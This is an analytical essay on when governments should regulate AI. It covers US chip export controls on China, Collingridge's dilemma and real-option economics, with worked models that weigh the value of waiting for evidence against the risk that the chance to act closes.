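# Acting Early or Waiting to Learn in AI Policy While Opportunities Close

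## The choice between committing now and waiting for evidence

Governments that make policy for artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to act as well as what to do. The United States, for example, can restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips this year, or it can wait until it knows how fast AI is advancing. If AI is about to become far more capable, chips withheld now may matter a great deal. If progress is slow, China will have years to build replacements, and the main effect of the restriction may be lost sales for American firms. Waiting a year or two would help show which is closer to the truth, but by then the restriction might no longer work, or Congress might no longer have the votes for it.

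Congress now faces this choice over exports of advanced AI chips to China. Only a few companies in the world can make such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the policy by letting Nvidia, which designs the best-known AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. But in November 2026 the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The push for limits followed allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. On December 3 a key Senate chairman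 agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, as Hamza Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of them would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is a generation ahead of the H200.

A ban like that is a commitment, meaning a policy step that is costly or slow to undo. Its 18-month minimum would apply regardless of what researchers learned about AI in the meantime. Other statutes and treaties are commitments too. A step's window is the period in which it is still possible and would still work. A chip ban has a window because advanced chips, like the machines that make them, are a chokepoint, meaning an input that few suppliers control and that others need. Once a country can produce its own, withholding them achieves little.

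### Three unknowns

Much of the argument over timing depends on three things that nobody knows well, each of which can turn a good policy into a bad one.

One factor is the size of the lead, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead, usually in months of progress. If a law made American developers stop for six months of testing before building on a new model, those with a two-year lead would still be ahead afterward. If their lead were only three months, a foreign rival would pass them halfway through, and the law would not reach the world's most capable system. The stakes could be large. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei likens a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. (Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has an interest in how governments treat leads.) A lead that long would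 leave plenty of room for caution, but it would also make a government very reluctant to risk any of it.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts a few months, rivals cannot catch up in time with whoever starts with the most compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), so banning chip sales to rivals now makes sense. If takeoff lasts fifteen years, the same ban gives a rival a reason to build its own chip industry, and the rival has enough time to finish it before the most powerful systems arrive.

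Forecasts do little to narrow down takeoff speed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes three plausible paths between now and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. Progress over the next few years is not quite the same thing as takeoff speed, but if experts cannot rule out either a plateau or a sharp acceleration before 2030, they can hardly say how long a takeoff would last.

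Another consideration is the offence–defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same effort. An AI system that finds software flaws is useful to both. If defenders gain more, because they can scan and repair their own code before anyone breaks in, a government should want such systems to spread quickly. If attackers gain more, it would be better to give trusted defenders access first. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, yet they consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. The balance may also vary by field. Amodei thinks that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and that a catastrophe there could be much more severe than one in cybersecurity. A release policy that suits a model's hacking skills could therefore be wrong for its knowledge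 of viruses.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Concern about when to control a technology predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. In his best-known sentence on the subject, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes, he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

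Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but change was very hard. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, presents the argument as a choice between two failures. Early control fails because predictions are unreliable, and late control fails because other technologies have come to depend on the one in question, so changing it means changing many of them. Control also becomes politically harder as a technology spreads, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, because people with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

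Collingridge held that nobody can predict the effects of a new technology, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and reverse it at little expense. Croy objects that this advice depends on the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, partly for monitoring, and someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy thinks knowledge comes in degrees. In 1990 people could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. That seems right for AI too. Policymakers have a fair idea of which harms to look out for, but a much poorer idea of when they might come or how large they would be.

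History also gives more reason for optimism than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives several reasons why rich democracies have managed many dangerous technologies well. Where a new product does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as exhaust from burning fuel, regulators can start late and catch up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers cut emissions. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, as in nuclear power or aviation, engineers built in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent operators maintained them. But catching up works only if the damage is gradual and nature can recover from it. The article also lists diffuse, loosely defined capabilities among the kinds of technology that have proved harder to manage. That is a fair description of general-purpose AI, which can perform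 a wide variety of tasks.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma." AI's capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or even harmful measures, which may then become entrenched. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned more strongly about delay, which could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt ahead suddenly. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) similarly warns that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it.

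This differs from Collingridge's dilemma in why acting late is a problem. With the car, the problem was entrenchment, which built up over decades. With AI, even a year or two might be too long a delay, because developers release new systems while researchers are still studying the old ones. Legislatures are even slower than researchers. Amodei writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

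One option is to work on some risks now and defer others until researchers know more about the capabilities involved. Google DeepMind takes this approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper accepts that precautions are more likely to backfire when the evidence behind them is thin, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It openly assumes that safety research will speed up alongside AI, so that researchers can still see a deferred risk coming before it arrives. A sudden jump in capabilities would make that assumption less likely to hold, and would also make waiting most dangerous.

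### Two ways to get it wrong

A government can commit to the wrong policy, or it can lose the chance to adopt the right one.

Commitments often go wrong because they guard against the wrong danger. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, recalls that officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and paid too little attention to exploding pressure vessels. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he writes, 95% of the compliance work is likely to go to requirements that hardly matter, while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. A legislature cannot rewrite its rules as easily as a company can, and Amodei gives this as a reason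 why Anthropic at first supported only process rules, which require disclosure, testing or reporting without limiting what anyone may build. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation.

A missed opportunity is harder to notice than a bad law, because it leaves nothing in place for people to complain about. Suppose a government waits three years for proof that a chip ban against a rival would make a difference. By the time it has the proof, the rival has its own chips and it is too late for the ban to work.

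Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think this contrast is overstated. They argue that governments get more than one chance to regulate AI and can change the rules as they learn. The European Commission, for example, announced that it would revise the European Union's AI Act before the Act had come fully into force. This is a good reply for testing standards and reporting duties, which a government can tighten later. But they also admit that agreement on regulation is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability to revision, so rules often persist after the evidence no longer supports them. A government can also try again only if it still has the means to act. Withholding chips in 2029, for example, would be of no use against a country that no longer needed them.

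Wrong commitments can have permanent effects too. If a chip ban pushes a rival into building its own factories, the factories will still be there after the ban ends.

### What happens while a government waits

Waiting is less safe because the world keeps changing in the meantime. Chips that Nvidia sells to Chinese companies this year will stay in Chinese data centres whatever Congress decides next year. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers set during training, once they have published them. In each case, the question is irreversibility, or how far anyone can later undo a step or the harm from not taking it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser regard not acting as itself a decision, and compare waiting for AI's problems to become clear with letting pollution run its course before cleaning up.

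Delay also gives interested parties time to influence how officials interpret the evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much it is safe to take. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and overfishing follows even where there are laws against it. Companies that sell AI chips have a similar reason to prefer reassuring estimates of the risk. A developer with a long lead might prefer alarming estimates if the resulting rules would hold back its competitors.

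There is still a good case for waiting. Keeping a choice open until more is known has value, which economists call option value, and a government gives up some of it when it commits. But the choice can also lapse while the government waits. In AI policy this can happen in three ways: a chokepoint weakens, a lead shrinks, or political support fades.

Chokepoints weaken when the countries they restrict smuggle what they need or learn to make it themselves (domestic substitution). Leads shrink as rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time for caution. A weaker chokepoint can also shrink a lead. Amodei calls US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment a major contributor to the American lead in AI. If he is right, that lead partly depends on how long the controls keep working.

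Political support for AI policy can change quickly. In June 2026 Amodei saw "a unique window of opportunity" because clear evidence of the risks, early signs of economic disruption and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act. Five months later, chip bills gained ground in Congress after a spy scandal. Such support can fade when the scandal does, whether or not anyone has learned more about AI by then.

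## What waiting is worth when the chance to act may disappear

In the 1970s, economists studying land and roads worked out how to value a delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later if few people turn out to care, but it cannot get the wilderness back after building. Preservation therefore has an advantage that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

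The mathematics is short. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with two periods. The planner decides now whether to develop the land, and learns at the start of the next period what each use of it is worth. A planner who ignores the coming information averages the benefits of each use over all possible futures and picks the use with the higher average. A planner who expects to learn can pick the better use in whichever future arrives. Option value is the difference between the two:

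option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the future benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E is the average over possible futures. The result is never negative, because choosing after learning which future will occur cannot do worse on average than choosing before. It is zero if the same use would be better in every future, because learning more would not change the choice. Fisher concedes that leaving this value out may seem irrational, but says that generations of analysts, including Fisher, did so.

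In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the idea for companies by comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. Pindyck (1990) gives a simple example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building it now yields $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50% chance of gaining $850 and otherwise spends nothing. The average gain is $425, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building at once, even though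 the firm gives up a year's revenue.

Whether to wait depends on what the delay costs. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake. Pindyck also mentions firms that cannot wait long, such as one whose mineral lease is about to expire, or one that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one company. In the widget example, a 23% chance of losing the market during the year would be enough to make building now the better choice. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information that would arrive in the meantime.

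### When costs and damage are both permanent

The widget firm does nothing irreversible by waiting, but a government that delays a regulation may. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, one favoring delay and the other favoring early action. If a government makes power companies install equipment to clean their smoke, and the pollution later proves fairly harmless, the money can't be recovered. That is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases emitted during the wait stay in the air for many years, whatever the government does afterwards, which is a reason to act early. Standard cost–benefit analysis ignores both, so it can recommend acting too early or too late.

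In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) illustrates the conflict between acting now and waiting with a numerical example. A policy to end emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton of the pollutant now does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal odds. The standard calculation supports adopting the policy now because its benefits exceed its costs by $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm has risen is worth $0.087 billion more. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of the original 2%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better than waiting by $0.162 billion.

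More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in this example, even when it makes the worst outcome worse. If the harm will be either zero or $40, instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows to $0.506 billion. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle." Waiting helps only if the pollutant turns out to do little harm, because the government then avoids a policy it would have regretted. It would adopt the policy anyway if the harm turned out to be high.

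All of this assumes the government can still adopt the policy in ten years. Pindyck wrote in 1998 that adopting a policy is rarely "a now or never proposition", which is reasonable for power stations, since a government can order them to install cleaner equipment at almost any time. But the assumption matters, because with the original figures, a 15% chance that the policy would become impossible during the ten years would cancel the advantage of waiting.

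Climate economists have not settled whether the irreversible cost of a policy matters more than the irreversible harm from emissions. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, finds that studies that leave out catastrophes give some support to moving slowly. In Pindyck's own models, this is because adopting a policy commits society to a large cost, whereas a short period of inaction adds only that period's emissions. This reason for waiting no longer holds when the chance to act may disappear, because even a short delay can then leave the government unable to adopt the policy at all.

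Studies that allow for catastrophes can favour earlier and stricter action, but only if pollution strongly affects how likely the catastrophe is. In a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed that Pindyck describes, a catastrophe that is equally likely at any level of pollution is a reason to pollute more, since restraint would not prevent it. Similarly, a possible AI disaster is a reason to adopt a measure early only if the measure would make the disaster less likely or less severe.

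### A worked example

According to the OECD, this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It also requires that the choice still be available after the learning. A small model shows how much this matters, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of any real AI risk.

Imagine that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger from AI is real (p = 0.3). A measure against it would bring a gain of 100 if the danger is real (B = 100) and a cost of 20 if it is not (C = 20). Acting now is worth

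pB − (1 − p)C = 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16.

If the government waits a year and learns whether the danger is real, it will adopt the measure only if it is, and so avoid any chance of losing the 20. If it were certain to still have the chance to act, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is 14 more than acting now. That 14 is the expected loss from acting when there is no danger, and it is the most that waiting can save.

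But the government may lose its chance to act while it waits. Window survival, written s, is the probability that the step is still possible and effective after the wait. Waiting is then worth s × pB, or 30s, which equals 16 when s is 0.53. If s is lower, the government should act now. For a window with the same chance of closing each month it remains open, a one-year survival probability of 0.53 means a half-life of about 13 months, the time within which it has an even chance of closing. The government should therefore wait if it estimates a half-life of two years, and act now if it estimates six months.

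A year of research may not settle the question. If it reveals the truth only half the time, the government otherwise knows no more than it did at the start. It can still act on the original odds if the window is open, which is worth 16. Waiting is now worth s × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 16), or 23s, and the threshold for s rises to 0.70, which corresponds to a half-life of about 23 months. The answer therefore depends heavily on how quickly evidence about AI arrives.

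The loss from a mistake, C, also affects whether to wait. With full learning and C at 40 instead of 20, acting now is worth only 2, and the government should wait if the window has at least a 7% chance of staying open. With C at 5, acting now is worth 26.5, and waiting makes sense only if that chance is above 88%. Steps that would do little harm if mistaken, or that can be reversed, are therefore easier to justify early.

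*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who has already waited, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a government will still be able to act after waiting a year. Its position is then worth 8 if it learns nothing during the year and 15 if it learns the truth, so the information is worth 7. But acting at the start was worth 16, 1 more than waiting to learn, so the government should not have waited.

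*Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) models an investor who is gradually learning how much oil is in a reserve and whose right to invest expires on a known date. Waiting to learn is worth a lot at first and less as the deadline approaches, because there is less time left to learn. The investor can at least wait until near the deadline without losing the chance to invest. A government waiting to restrict chips has no such assurance, because it does not know in advance when a rival's engineers will succeed.

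The model also treats the measure as all or nothing, the case in which the theory is best established. When a policy can be of any size, economists disagree about how often the prospect of learning justifies holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the prospect of learning justifies it in more cases than most recognise, though with exceptions.

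### Why the average window misleads

So far we have assumed that the window for acting is equally likely to stay open whether or not the danger is real. That is doubtful for AI, because very fast progress would make some dangers more likely and also leave less time to act.

Suppose the window has a 40% chance of surviving the year if the danger is real and an 83% chance if it is not. The government will want the measure only if the danger is real, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12, less than the 16 from acting now. If the government instead put the average chance of survival, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.83 = 0.70, into the formula for full learning, it would value waiting at 21 and wrongly decide to wait.

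The average is misleading because, in this example, more than four-fifths of the 0.70 comes from the harmless world, where the measure stays available but the government has no reason to use it. The government has to estimate the chance that the window stays open if the danger is real, and the break-even point for that chance is still 0.53.

Waiting is worth less when learning is slow. If the year has only an even chance of revealing whether the danger is real, waiting is worth about 6. When the research is inconclusive, the government still learns whether the window is open. Windows stay open more often if the danger is not real, so an open window is mild evidence of safety. It lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 17%, at which point the measure is barely worth adopting. If the window has closed, the danger is more likely to be real than it first seemed, and the government can no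 longer act.

The opportunity to act can also be more likely to survive if the danger is real, because alarming incidents might sustain political support, whereas in a harmless world the public would lose interest. If the chance of survival is 0.9 in the dangerous world and 0.61 in the harmless one, the average is again 0.70, but waiting is worth 27, clearly more than acting now. Evidence about how long similar windows have lasted is therefore of limited use on its own, particularly if most of it comes from technologies that turned out to be less dangerous than people feared.

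### The argument that regulators should hold back

Opponents of early AI rules have used option theory too. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) responds to the complaint that the law cannot keep up with AI. He thinks the lag is often worthwhile. Regulators hold what he calls a "regulatory real option", which means they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to cover the lost flexibility as well as the ordinary costs.

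He thinks AI would still be governed in the meantime. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already relate to it, and the government has consumer protection and product recall powers. He tells critics who say the risks are too great to wait that rushed state laws are a poor way to deal with speculative risks, which the federal government should handle. For threats to humanity's survival, he considers detection more important than prevention.

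The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a fuller version of the case in comments to the White House science office. It recommends "strategic forbearance," under which agencies apply existing law and gather evidence before writing rules specific to AI. It cites as a precedent the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless there was a serious incident. Companies still needed launch licences and had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits the law with helping to create a thriving industry and says regulators now have enough flight data to write good standards.

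These arguments work well where the power to regulate does not weaken with time. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Rinehart was writing about bills in Texas and Virginia. The Texas bill would have required distributors of AI systems to take care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. A state that turns down such a bill can pass it two years later with better evidence, and existing discrimination law applies while it waits, so s is close to 1 in the model. The space law was similar, because Congress was not going to lose its ability to regulate rockets and the people most exposed to the danger had agreed to it. The law's exception for serious incidents also allowed rules to be introduced early if one occurred.

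A ban on chip exports, however, can become useless while Congress still has the legal power to impose it, because the target country can replace imported chips with its own. Rinehart treats the option to regulate as one that governments can keep indefinitely, but financial options usually expire. Existing law is not much help either, since consumer protection law can punish a company that deceives its customers but cannot slow a rival country's chip industry.

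His point about detection has the same weakness. Detecting a danger is useful if people can still act on it. If the chance to act remains in only 40% of the cases where the danger is real, even perfect detection comes too late in the other 60%. The essay *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern AI well, so those that wait for uncertainty to resolve may have too little time left to prepare.

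Rinehart and ICLE argue more convincingly that mistakes are expensive. ICLE cites an estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. ICLE also argues that premature rules prevent the market experiments that would have shown regulators what to regulate. In the worked example, doubling the cost of a mistake made waiting the better choice except when the chance to act was most likely to disappear. Someone who expects an early AI law to be very costly and hard to repeal can therefore oppose it without assuming that the chance to act will last.

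### What the model leaves out

Harm can occur during the wait, but the worked example assumes that the measure would do as much good if adopted in a year as it would today, provided the window is still open. Pindyck's 2001 model of pollution counts the harm of delay separately. In the original case, society gains $1.243 billion from acting at once, and $0.824 billion of that comes from avoiding the pollution of the ten-year wait. If a year's delay reduced the AI measure's benefit by a fifth, waiting would be worth 24s instead of 30s, and the threshold would rise from 0.53 to 0.67. The required half-life would rise from about 13 months to about 20.

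The model also treats the window's survival as a fact of nature, like the decay rate of a pollutant. But other people respond to what a government does and what they expect it to do. Pindyck notes that firms would put off buying cleaner equipment if they thought the government might soon reverse its policy. A rival that expects a chip ban in a year might instead rush to buy as many chips as it can and invest more in its own factories. If that lowered s from 0.6 to 0.5, the government should act now instead of waiting.

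Reactions can also weaken the argument for acting. If domestic substitution reduced B from 100 to 70 regardless of when the ban came, acting now would be worth only 7. The government should then wait if the window had at least a one-in-three chance of staying open.

The hardest number to agree on is p. Pindyck observes that people hold widely different, often strong opinions about how likely a climate catastrophe is, and takes this as a sign of how little anyone knows. The same is true of AI. One way to deal with this is to ask how probable the danger would have to be to justify acting. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) studies a government that does not know whether the costs of pollution are trending up or down, and that updates its belief as it observes them. Its best policy is to act once its confidence in a rising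 trend passes a threshold. That threshold rises over time, so a government that has waited should require more certainty than it did at the start.

In their model the chance to act never goes away. A closing window lowers the confidence that a government should require. In the worked example with full learning, acting now is better whenever p is above C / (C + (1 − s)B), which gives these figures:

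| Chance that the window survives the year | Acting now is better if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (never) |
| 90% | 67% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 0% | 17% |

If waiting is free, the government should hold out for proof. If this year is its only chance, a probability of 17% is enough.

Suppose two officials agree on every number except the danger, which one puts at 20% and the other at 50%. If the window for action has a 70% chance of staying open, the more worried official should want to act now and the other should want to wait. At 90% both should wait, and at 10% both should act. Studying how long the window will last may therefore help them agree on a policy, even if they never agree about the danger.

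## How quickly waiting produces useful evidence

As the worked example showed, the case for waiting depends heavily on how fast evidence arrives. That speed depends on where the evidence comes from.

Learning by waiting means getting evidence as time passes, even if use of the technology doesn't spread. Researchers finish their studies, engineers find flaws in existing systems, and slow effects become visible. Other evidence arrives only because somebody scales up the technology or deploys it, which is learning by doing. For example, nobody could have measured how chatbots affect homework before large numbers of pupils had them.

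Waiting to learn can mean holding AI back, which requires early regulation, or delaying regulation, which lets AI spread. Economists who disagree about how society learns also disagree about which kind of waiting is wise.

### If time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster strikes at a random date. From then on, every sector using the new technology does damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

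People in this economy learn passively. As Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) explain in the working-paper version, the disaster is equally likely to arrive, and so to reveal the danger, whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident, according to the rule

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

Here µ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology would cause the disaster. Years without a disaster lower µ only to the extent that a dangerous technology would have been likely to cause one by then. If µ starts at 30% and λ is 10% a year, µ falls to about 28% after one year without a disaster and 14% after ten.

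Since the evidence arrives anyway, nobody needs to adopt the technology early to learn about it. Holding back also protects a sector, because it can't be stuck with the technology if it isn't using it when disaster strikes. The best plan is to let a sector switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. The least harmful sectors switch first and the others follow as confidence grows, so adoption is gradual and typically speeds up.

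Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology later if it improves faster, when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. This is because faster growth makes permanent losses much larger. With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent yearly loss that grows by 3% a year has a present value of 50 times the first year's loss. If it grows by 4%, the present value is 100 times the first year's loss. The extra percentage point of growth doubles the present value of the permanent loss but adds nothing to what a sector gains by switching this year.

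For example, suppose the new technology is 20% more productive than the old one, which grows by 2% a year. If the new technology is dangerous, there is a 2% chance of disaster each year. After a disaster, it would do damage worth twice its output, and half the sectors using it would be stuck with it. Under their adoption rule, a sector should switch if the probability of danger is below 21% when the new technology grows by 3% a year, and if it is below 13% when growth is 4%.

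This result does not always hold, because faster growth also widens the new technology's advantage over the old one, which can outweigh the extra caution for a while. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a society that waits ten years ends up with the same technology it would have had by then if it had started at once. AI developers fund research partly with money from customers, so slower adoption would probably slow improvement, and society would lose more by waiting than the model implies.

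Without government intervention, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. In their model, setting a separate tax for each sector would solve the problem. If such taxes are impractical, the government can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

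All this assumes that the government can ban a sector from switching at any time. If political support for such bans will last only two years, a ban that should run for ten has to become law within those two. Otherwise companies will switch as soon as the government can no longer stop them, and some will be unable to switch back. In this model, having limited time to pass a ban therefore makes early restriction more urgent, as long as the government can still relax the rule when the evidence is reassuring.

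### If only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans thinks passive learning is the wrong assumption for AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that learning by doing generally reverses the argument for going slowly and favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react earlier. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

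A related paper, Gans (2024), *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives a formula for this kind of learning. Suppose a share I of sectors use a technology for one period and no harm appears. The probability that it is harmful then falls from µ to

µ(1 − I) / (µ(1 − I) + 1 − µ)

If no harm appears, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from 30% to about 18% when half the sectors use it, and to zero when all of them do. If nobody uses it, the probability stays at 30%, however long the government waits. A ban therefore prevents society from learning about the risk as well as from becoming more productive. If harm does appear and the technology is easy to withdraw, the damage lasts one period.

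The formula favours the case for speed because it assumes that a single period of universal use reveals any harm. Leaded petrol, which Gans cites as a technology that governments eventually regulated away, did its damage far more slowly. He also describes how light-water nuclear reactors became standard because the US Navy chose them for submarines, even though heavy-water reactors were probably safer. Companies followed the navy, and the alternatives fell behind. Reversing a technology can therefore be very expensive even when it is physically possible.

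*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion piece, more cautiously recommends running small experiments that might expose harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Such experiments are better at detecting a harm than at ruling one out. By Gans's own formula, if a tenth of sectors tried the technology without trouble, the probability of harm would fall only from 30% to 28%.

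Fast deployment brings knowledge sooner, but it may also make the regulator less likely to still be able to act, through the entrenchment that Collingridge described. In the worked example, if the government can still act after a year, its position is worth 30 with the truth known and 16 with nothing learned. Suppose slow deployment gives it a 50% chance of learning the truth and an 80% chance of still being able to act. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 23, or about 18. If fast deployment raises the chance of learning to 90% but lowers the chance of being able to act to 70%, waiting is worth about 20, so fast deployment is better. If the chance of being able to act falls to 60%, waiting is worth only about 17, and slow deployment is better.

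Gans's argument is therefore strongest for products that a company can switch off, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, and much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Regulators usually learn both from wider use of a technology and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm can never scale back down, so scaling up produces evidence but risks locking in something dangerous. Waiting at the current scale also produces evidence, but it delays the benefits. Some evidence can require both scale and time. For example, a side effect might appear only after wide use over a long period, so neither a large, quick trial nor a small, long one would reveal it.

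In this model, the firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how much more. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it would collect an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator may use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated schemes, and it wants the policy that does best in the worst case.

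The answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap that the regulator places on the technology's scale in each period. The firm can expand up to the cap without charge, but no further. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. The cap rises sooner after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy offers a better guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm knows and however much more risk than society it wants to take. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more than the regulator, it can use that knowledge only to go slower than the cap. Because the firm likes risk more than society does, it will slow down only when it sees a good reason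 to, and society then benefits from its caution too.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A regulator might announce a tax and later find that enforcing it no longer makes sense, and a firm that expected this could change its behaviour to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of scales, then among policies with the first theorem's guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. The cap is always what the regulator would choose at that point anyway, so in principle an agency could set it year by year without a law to bind it.

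They also consider a technology that can become safer over time, for example because researchers find ways to prevent the harm. If safety improves more slowly as the technology spreads, a speed limit allows more time for safety work as well as for learning.

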